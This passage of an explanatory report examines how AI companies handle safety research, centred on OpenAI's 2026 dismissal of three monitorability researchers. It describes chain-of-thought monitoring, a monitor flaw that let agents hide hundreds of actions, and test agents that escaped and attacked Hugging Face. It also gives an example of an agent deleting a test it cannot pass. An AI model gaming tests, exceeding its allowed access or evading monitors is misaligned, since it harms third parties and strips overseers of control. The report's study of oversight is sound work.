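Cunningham went to METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He was the lead author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), which examines whether recursive self-improvement could accelerate without further help from people. In this process, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones.

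They drew AI progress as a diagram of causes and effects and looked for loops in it. They measured each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop shows how large each improvement is relative to the one before. In an invented example, a 1 per cent improvement in AI makes research 0.5 per cent faster, and 1 per cent faster research improves AI by 0.8 per cent. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so an initial gain of 1 per cent leads to another of 0.4 per cent, then 0.16, and the gains fade. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

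Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated from existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own, but seemed to be getting stronger. The result was mixed news for AI companies, so we can't infer from it whether OpenAI would have let Cunningham publish it.

The paper continued his work on the economics of AI only in a broad sense. His team at OpenAI had studied how people used AI and how it affected the economy, while the new paper looked at how AI might speed up its own development. No one has reported that OpenAI refused to let him study this question. The paper is closer to safety research than a study of office jobs would be, because very fast progress could leave people little time to find and correct dangerous behaviour.

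Cunningham left OpenAI with his training as an economist and his understanding of how an AI company works. He no longer had OpenAI's private data on its users or its records of how much AI speeds up its own researchers, which would have been especially useful for this paper, but he could work openly with outsiders. His eight co-authors came from METR, Epoch AI and several universities, and METR paid for the research.

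Researchers who move to an outside evaluator can still have some access to companies. METR's staff later worked inside Anthropic, but the company controlled how much of the evidence they could publish.

### The end of the Mission Alignment team

In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had split up the team's seven employees. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Achiam became "chief futurist" and said he would support the same mission by studying how the world would change in response to AI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had reassigned the others to different parts of the business.

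Despite a name that resembles Superalignment's, the team's job was mainly to help employees and the public understand the company's mission and AI's effects, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, so ending it was not clearly a veto of safety research. The closure is more relevant here for its possible effect on the projects that Brundage had been transferring from AGI Readiness. If the transfers went ahead, those projects lost their team twice in about 16 months. Research can end this way without anyone rejecting it, because the people who understand it move to teams with other priorities and nobody takes it over.

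Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta, like OpenAI, had spread safety staff across their organisations. The companies argued that safety should be part of everyone's work and not isolated in one group. Critics replied that a dedicated team was the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment's experience gives some support to both sides. The team could not get the chips it asked for, despite its famous leaders and a public promise of computing power. But because it was a separate team with a stated budget, people could notice that it had not received what OpenAI had promised.

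## OpenAI, 2026: three dismissed safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for raising safety concerns or working closely with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Most of the dispute is about how they communicated with people outside the company. Their case differs from that of the Superalignment team, which could not get the chips it asked for. The three do not describe a research project that managers stopped, no order to end their work has become public, and OpenAI says it funds research on the same subject.

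### Reading a model's reasoning

Balesni and Korbak worked on monitorability, or how well people can detect what an AI system is doing. In late 2024 OpenAI released a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. A person or another AI model can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that is asked to make a program pass its tests might write that it will delete the one test it cannot pass. A monitor that reads this has a chance to stop it.

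The method works because an ordinary language model does only a limited amount of calculation for each word. To solve a long problem, it has to write down partial results and read them back. Developers could build a model that feeds its internal numbers back into itself, so that it can calculate for longer without writing anything. Such a model might perform better, but a monitor would have less to read. Even in existing models, the written reasoning may leave out something that affected the answer.

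In 2025, before either man joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper calling on developers to preserve this source of evidence. The Wall Street Journal reports that Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper recommended that developers test monitorability in a standard way and publish the results, according to The Next Web (2026). It also recommended weighing monitorability against a model's abilities when deciding whether to train or release it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author, so the subject had support near the top of the company.

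### A proposal to keep the reasoning readable

In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki.

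By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, arguing that companies should agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. Associated Press (2026) reports that the three researchers also wrote, in a later letter, that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

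If only one developer gave up a more powerful design, it could fall behind its competitors, so the proposal needed support from several companies. That gave Balesni a good reason to consult outsiders, but it also made the conversations risky for OpenAI. To explain why a design is dangerous, a researcher may have to say how it works, which the company may regard as a trade secret.

The proposal was about what companies should build, so if OpenAI's executives had rejected it, they would have vetoed a product change, and research on monitorability could have continued. It is not clear how the board member and the executive responded. In October OpenAI said it agreed that preserving monitorability required a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, but did not say what it would commit to.

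### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI's researchers read the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Balesni wanted to preserve chains of thought for this kind of use.

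OpenAI's leaders also agreed to work with METR on an investigation, but people inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak warned that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR then contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

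By their own accounts, Balesni and Korbak both had an approved reason to talk to Greenblatt. It is less clear how far the approval went. A company may let an employee discuss a subject with a named person but expect him to use company systems, where it can see what he sends. It may also approve one document and object to the next. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave either man, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a clear rule or an unwritten expectation.

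### From a news story to three dismissals

METR published its report in late August. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he worried publicly about a race to develop models that people cannot monitor.

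Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others in September, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

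All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving any to The Information. Nobody has publicly identified the site's source.

Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if somebody steals the phone. But they also destroy evidence that might have cleared the researchers, and OpenAI cannot use the missing messages to prove that the researchers revealed a secret.

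### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, let outside evaluators work inside it, and keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and external ones. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

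OpenAI's leaders had apparently already seen the letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that a research leader had told staff in a memo the day before that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In a public reply on 9 October, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would continue to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

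| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Safety advocacy or contact with evaluators, with other reasons as a pretext | Several breaches of the rules on sensitive information |
| Contact with outsiders | Approved, and part of Korbak's job | The mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluator |
| Signal | A normal way to keep messages secure | Not approved, but not the only reason |
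| Leaked secrets | They never shared any outside OpenAI | It suspected them of a leak, but has published no finding |
| Explanation | Spoken, brief and without details | Employment matters are generally private |

Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Korbak said he was told that he had interacted with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", and an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that Signal was not approved. Both sides therefore connect his dismissal partly to how he communicated. They disagree about whether this breach was serious, whether there were other breaches, and whether OpenAI would have overlooked it in someone less outspoken.

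OpenAI's public explanation has stayed vague. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company cited a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Yet OpenAI told NPR, whose article KJZZ carried, that the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it did concern that work. OpenAI may have a good reason to withhold the details, since describing a leaked secret could spread it further. But it could still give each researcher a confidential written explanation, and the researchers say it never did.

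The timing gives some support to both sides. The three had been raising concerns for months, and OpenAI fired them only after it investigated a leak and searched their phones, which fits its explanation. But the dismissals came about five weeks after METR published a damaging report with Korbak's help. Balesni is unsure of the motive. In late October he said part of him hoped it was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

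### The separate case of Jasmine Wang

OpenAI gave Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, a different reason. She says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before her dismissal, but it didn't. In September she mistakenly opened a sensitive email to the executive, reported it immediately and showed it to nobody.

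An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company did not have a problem with the access itself. OpenAI has not said whether it objects to something Wang did with the access or to something else. If her account is complete, she seems to have made the kind of good-faith mistake that the company promised to forgive. An independent investigator could check much of her story using the inbox's access records, to see when and how often she opened it, and any request she made to the IT department, which should still exist.

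Wang was also a prominent advocate of slowing AI development. According to the researchers' letter, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced work so that safety research can catch up. In July, more than a thousand people who worked at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for this. Her signature alone is a poor explanation for her dismissal, because so many others signed. Her leading part in the campaign might have attracted more attention, but no public evidence connects it to the decision.

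Her case also makes it harder to explain the three dismissals by a single cause. Contact with METR may explain Korbak's dismissal but not hers, which involved an executive's inbox. OpenAI describes all three cases as breaches of the same policies and fired all three researchers at the same hour, although it gave them different reasons in private.

### A dispute about permission

OpenAI's public record counts against the idea that it banned monitorability research. In its reply of 9 October, it said it continued to "invest significant resources" in the subject and pointed to published studies and to tests it had released for others to use. In November it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This finding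 was unfavorable to OpenAI, which sells increasingly capable models.

These publications do not show that OpenAI approved every project on the subject. Managers could support tests of how readable current models are and still refuse to study a secret design or to abandon a design that performed badly on those tests. The researchers say they raised concerns about new designs, but they have not described an experiment that managers rejected.

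The dismissals therefore do not fit the definition of unofficial continuation. House and Nakamura kept working after being ordered to stop, whereas Balesni and Korbak say they were doing work that OpenAI had approved. If OpenAI is right, the unofficial part was the channel they used. A researcher can get into trouble this way without meaning to defy anyone, especially on a project that requires talking often with outsiders. Korbak has since asked companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors.

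Checking for a double standard could help settle the dispute. Investigators questioned other employees in September, and some of them may also have used Signal for work. If OpenAI dismissed everyone who had done what the three researchers did, its explanation would be much stronger. If colleagues who had done the same but had not criticised its plans received only warnings, that would support the researchers. OpenAI could disclose the number of similar breaches and the penalties without revealing anything about its models.

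No public document shows what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, what it authorised them to share, or who decided to fire them. It is also unclear whether they have resumed their research at another organisation. They still comment on OpenAI's plans, which is advocacy rather than a continuation of the research.

### When executives refused more monitoring

Two other OpenAI employees described a clearer refusal. In late September, The New York Times reported (in an article republished by DT Next) that they had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

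The two employees spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to discuss sensitive matters. The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is better documented than a complaint that rests only on memory. The newspaper also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to treat its reporting with care but does not make the emails less authentic.

This counts as a veto because somebody asked for a specific safety measure and executives declined it. It probably was not suppression, since they cited the schedule and nothing suggests that they feared what a monitor would find. The refusal could still have limited safety research, because researchers study misbehaviour through records of it in testing and can't analyse what nobody noticed or recorded.

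OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the comments the newspaper quoted, he did not dispute the emails or explain why executives had put the release date first.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. If so, better monitoring could have given the company a chance to stop them sooner. It might not have prevented the attack, because a monitor can miss an alarming message and staff can ignore an alert. The article does not say that the two employees set up their own monitoring after the refusal, and they may not have had the access to do so.

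### What outside evaluators may see

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outsiders "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. It is harder to judge whether outsiders now have less access and scope, because the earlier arrangement with METR was also restrictive.

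METR and Redwood Research had each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring agents from 21 July to 11 August. This was separate from the Hugging Face inquiry. The researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them and did not let them take its laptops out of the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut.

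In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar commitment, and it started first. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) explained that the company wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish information that would help criminals or competitors, so it would let evaluators see much of that information and report their conclusions. Anthropic says that it cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge.

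Anthropic still withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture from METR, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Architecture, the internal design of a model, was also the subject of the leak at OpenAI. Without seeing the design, METR can still test whether an existing Anthropic model reveals its reasoning, but it may find it harder to explain a problem or predict whether the next model will be worse. Anthropic's concern is also understandable, because an evaluator who learned a valuable design would still know it when working with a competitor.

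Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, has the lowest of three tiers of access. At that level, an evaluator works on a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

The four groups listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* have different tasks:

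- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can choose its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will examine whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
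- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's task includes a version of the question that Balesni and Korbak cared about. OpenAI let outsiders study it six weeks after the dismissals, which makes it less plausible that the company wanted to stop such research altogether. The terms of access were more disappointing. An employee who wants to know what colleagues are worried about would normally start with Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

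| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October, after the work had ended | October | November |
| Staff | One from each group | Six | Six, for four months |
| Main limits | Escorts; only some technical staff | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | Pre-approved staff; no internal Slack |
| Publication | A broad summary | Findings, with redactions METR can challenge | Two reports, with redactions Apollo can explain |

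Apollo has some useful protection. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

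Apollo cannot publish something it learned only in a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and say how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cancelled an unfavourable test, and no document mentions the cancellation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, readers might learn that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but not that the statement was about a cancelled test.

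Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The published terms support the critics' claim that this is not employee-like access. The assessments could still be useful, since METR's earlier review found serious weaknesses even with an escort.

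### Are other employees afraid to speak?

Most of the evidence that the dismissals frightened other staff comes from the three researchers. Korbak says colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These reports are plausible because anyone at OpenAI could see that two people who had worked closely with METR's contractor had lost their jobs and that outsiders could not learn exactly why. But the researchers have a stake in the dispute, and no named current employee has confirmed the claim.

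Wang also said the three researchers were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The similarity may have made staff more nervous, but two disputed cases do not show that OpenAI treats critics more harshly than other employees who share documents.

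The rules for evaluators may discourage some conversations, regardless of why the researchers were dismissed. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who wanted to report a manager's decision confidentially would probably stay silent. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this problem.

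A better test would be an anonymous survey asking employees whether they had dropped a question, softened a report or avoided an evaluator since October. Kempner gathered this kind of evidence by interviewing scientists whose research had come under political attack and asking what they had changed in their work. An outside organisation would have to run the survey at OpenAI, since employees who fear the company are unlikely to tell it so.

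### Investigations and lawsuits

Public officials have taken more interest in OpenAI's testing than in the dismissals. On 9 September, before OpenAI fired the researchers, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the company when its Safety and Security Committee had learned of the agents' attacks and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). The researchers addressed their October letter to this committee, which advises OpenAI's board on safety. A full answer to Blumenthal could show how OpenAI's leaders respond when the committee disagrees with them.

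On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough security or monitoring. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the hack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

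The case could still produce evidence about refused safety work. Bonta blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, and any emails in which executives declined more monitoring would be relevant to that claim. Much of what the public knows about Meta's Project Mercury came from documents in a lawsuit about harm to users. The California suit has not reached the stage where such documents emerge, and its allegations remain unproven.

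As of late November, the press had not reported a lawsuit by the three researchers or an official inquiry into their dismissals. The researchers may have decided not to sue, be negotiating privately, or need more time to prepare a case.

### What whistleblower law protects

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model causing injuries after its developer loses control of it. A developer may not punish such an employee for giving certain information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the reported problem.

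The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A finding that a chatbot gives biased answers would not meet the catastrophic-risk test, and neither would most estimates of lost jobs.

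The law seems more likely to protect the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring, because they complained to people with authority over the tests. If they reasonably thought the tests could lead to a catastrophe, OpenAI could not lawfully punish them for saying so. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a report that managers had broken the framework could be protected even if there was no imminent danger. But the law does not require executives to grant the employees' request.

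Balesni and Korbak have a weaker case. METR, Redwood Research, Greenblatt and journalists are not on the list of people who may receive a protected disclosure. This part of the law therefore does not protect a conversation with an outside evaluator, even if the employer arranged it. The concerns Balesni and Korbak raised with OpenAI's managers could qualify, but the two would have to show that they were warning of a sufficiently serious danger and not only arguing for a better policy. California's older whistleblower law covers employees more generally when they report suspected breaches of the law to officials or managers, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators.

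If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. This matters in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where only the company has the investigation file, because the company would have to produce strong evidence of the alleged breaches instead of just asserting them.

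SB 53 does not give researchers the right to continue a project that a manager has stopped. It protects them when they pass on information, but not when they gather more by using the company's chips or data without permission. A researcher who had already found a catastrophic danger could tell the attorney general about the result and the order to stop. If she first ran another month of forbidden experiments to strengthen her case, she would give the company a separate reason to fire her, and perhaps the evidence it needed to defend that decision in court.

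## How authority, visibility and rewards affect unofficial safety work

A researcher who wants to continue after a veto has to guess whether managers will notice and what she could gain or lose. Her managers' behaviour also affects her before any veto, because a researcher who expects one may never develop the idea.

### Why close supervision reduces initiative

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A research manager has the right to reject any proposal. But if he knows much less about the subject than the researcher, he will usually approve what she suggests, so she has the real authority.

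In their model, a manager and a researcher can carry out one of several projects or none. At first neither knows which projects are good, and some are bad enough that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. The manager learns all about the projects with probability E, and the researcher with probability e. An informed manager picks his own favourite. If only the researcher is informed, she proposes her favourite and he approves it. If neither is informed, they carry out no project.

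The researcher gains b if her favourite goes ahead, perhaps because it interests her or helps her career. Learning about the projects takes effort. Suppose this effort costs her e²/2, so that each further improvement in her chances costs more than the last. Her effort matters only when the manager is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. She therefore chooses e to make this as large as possible:

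(1 − E)eb − e²/2

As she increases her effort e, her expected gain rises at a rate of (1 − E)b and the burden of the effort rises at a rate of e. She stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, at e = (1 − E)b. The table shows what happens as the manager becomes better informed, with b fixed at 1.

| | E = 0.2 | E = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's effort, e | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the manager approves her proposal, (1 − E)e | 0.64 | 0.09 |
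| Chance that the manager picks a project himself, E | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Chance that nothing happens, (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.16 | 0.21 |

If the researcher had kept her effort at 0.8, the chance of approval would have fallen from 0.64 to 0.24 just because the manager overruled her more often. She responds by trying less, which lowers it further, to 0.09. The company also ends up with no project slightly more often, even though its manager knows more.

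A manager might therefore prefer to know less, but only if he and the researcher want nearly the same things. With these numbers, and ignoring the effort he spends on learning, her favourite project would have to be worth, on average, at least 91 per cent as much to him as his own favourite. That might be true of a better display or a cheaper manufacturing process, but it is less likely for a study that could delay a product or help people suing the company.

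The result depends on several assumptions. The company does at most one project, and each person learns everything or nothing. The researcher's pay is fixed, so money does not motivate her. An uninformed manager approves her proposal because he expects it to do him no harm on average. This last assumption is doubtful for safety research, since a manager may refuse a study of his product because he cannot predict what it will find. Aghion and Tirole mention a variation in which one project would cause the manager a loss, and he approves a proposal only after seeing evidence that it is not that project. A safety researcher can rarely offer such evidence before doing the study.

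### Overload, deadlines and silence

Managers who supervise many teams have less time to study each proposal, so their subordinates gain real authority. Aghion and Tirole find that a company does best if its managers are somewhat overloaded, since busy managers cannot interfere much and their staff know it. This fits Hewlett-Packard, where the founders visited Chuck House's division once a year.

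In the same model, a short deadline also helps the researcher, because the manager loses profit while he checks her proposal. That reasoning applies when the proposal is for a product that the company wants to sell quickly. A safety test may delay someone else's product, and then a deadline gives the manager a reason to refuse. OpenAI's executives cited the release schedule when two employees asked for better monitoring.

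A researcher may also know things that would help her manager investigate, such as which projects are worth considering. In the model, she tells him only if his choice of project would give her, on average, more than a fraction e of what she would gain from her own choice, where e is effort. At an effort of 0.8, the threshold is 80 per cent. If his choice falls short, she keeps quiet, so secrecy can begin before anyone has refused a project.

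Nobody in Aghion and Tirole's model can run a project without approval, so it helps explain how many ideas reach a manager, not how many researchers defy him. They contrast it with models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes, and closer checks make people behave better. An explicit order to stop is similar, because it tells the researcher what she must not do. A company that increases supervision to catch the few who disobey may therefore also receive fewer ideas from everyone else.

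### A simple calculation after a veto

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not the result of a study. Suppose a researcher continues after a veto if:

personal value + expected reward > expected penalty + cost

Personal value is how much the work matters to the researcher even if nobody thanks her. The expected reward is the prize for success multiplied by the chance of getting it, and the expected penalty is the punishment multiplied by the chance of discovery. The cost is her time and any materials she has to find.

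| | Personal value | Expected reward | Expected penalty | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 12 is more than 9, so he continues |
| Safety researcher | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 is less than 9, so she stops |

The inventor and the safety researcher care equally about their work and face the same risks. The inventor continues because his work could lead to a successful product, and companies often forgive people who make them money. The safety researcher's work could give the company a reason to withdraw a product, so she continues only if the work is worth more than 9 to her personally.

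Safety work can bring some reward. A finding can save a company from a lawsuit, and it can build the researcher's reputation outside the company if she is allowed to publish it. These rewards are less certain than a share of the credit for a profitable invention, and some come only after she has left.

Visibility affects whether unofficial work continues by changing the expected penalty. An expected penalty of 6 could be a 30 per cent chance of a punishment worth 20. If computer records raised the chance of discovery to 90 per cent, the expected penalty would be 18, and even the inventor would stop. Work that needs few resources is less likely to be discovered, so its expected penalty is lower. At Meta, Cayce Savage needed no budget or private data to read public app reviews. If her expected penalty were 1 and her effort 0.5, a personal value of 2 would be enough for her to do the work.

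The inequality compares continuing with giving up, but some researchers can also leave, as Jan Leike did when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. For someone with an offer like that, secret work would have to be better than both obeying and taking the new job. This may partly explain why the known AI cases include more departures than hidden projects, although hidden projects are also much harder to find.

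People don't really add up their motives in this way, and someone who believes that lives are at stake may ignore the penalty. Still, the behaviour of Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele roughly fits, since they withdrew their nicotine paper because of the prospect of a long court fight.

### What responsible-AI staff said about their rewards

Interviews offer a partial test of these ideas. Companies use the term "responsible AI" for work on the fairness, transparency and accountability of their AI products, which overlaps with safety research. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews, mostly held in late 2019, with 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations. Twenty-one of the interviewees were in the United States. The researchers recruited people whom earlier interviewees recommended, and left out anyone whose job was only research.

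Eleven of the 26 interviewees did this work outside their official job. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews, and most interviewees said that the usual measures of success did not capture its effects. Product teams counted clicks, new customers and revenue. None of these figures showed the harms that staff had prevented, so some staff argued that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it after.

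Some of the volunteers still achieved a lot. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that it was about to release. Bootleggers similarly gather results before asking for official support. Nobody had necessarily forbidden the volunteers' work, though, so these cases mainly show that personal value can be enough to motivate unofficial work when the expected penalty is low. However, Rakova and colleagues report that some volunteers risked their careers.

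*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) provides more evidence of the risks. The researchers held 25 interviews, mainly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

Most colleagues were friendly to the ethics staff, but they had launch dates to meet. One former employee of a large technology company, whom the study calls Sam, said that nobody opposed her suggestions, but that teams told her they had no time. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This was a sensible way to persuade them, and it also made her work look more like work the company already rewarded.

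Making a business case for safety did not help when safety and profit conflicted. James, an intern at a company that depended on engagement, had to study whether to add friction to its AI products, which would make people use them less. To persuade the company, his team needed to show that it would lose more money without the change than with it. He never saw evidence that strong. Former Meta researchers gave similar testimony about proposals that threatened engagement.

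James also had three bosses in three months. With each reorganisation, a researcher can lose the manager who protected her project and the colleagues who knew what others had already tried. A company can therefore end unofficial work without knowing it exists.

Several interviewees described personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected to have to expose a serious problem himself and saw no protection for doing so. Other interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. A well-known dismissal can thus make employees at other companies expect harsher penalties.

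These studies support the idea that safety work brings small rewards and real risks. They are weaker evidence about defiance, because neither counted how many people continued after a manager told them to stop. Both samples were small and selective. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused. Some refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so people in the worst disputes may have been the least free to take part.

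### More official jobs, but similar obstacles

Recent research suggests that companies depend less on volunteers than they used to. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) summarizes earlier studies in which self-motivated advocates did much of the responsible AI work, and notes that many companies now make it part of people's jobs. But the same summary reports that staff who argue for more responsible technology often meet resistance from their leaders.

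*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account, covering 161 studies of industry staff published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers found that awareness had grown and the work had become more routine, but that many people still lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, so they were partly describing their own industry. The review is better evidence of which problems recur than of what causes them, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

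An official job makes it easier to get paid for safety work, but it doesn't necessarily change how the people who must act on that work are rewarded. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who use generative AI, identifies uncertainty, unclear responsibility and a lack of incentives as obstacles. Some managers neglected ethical questions because they assumed somebody else was dealing with them. Hiring a responsible-AI team could make that assumption more common.

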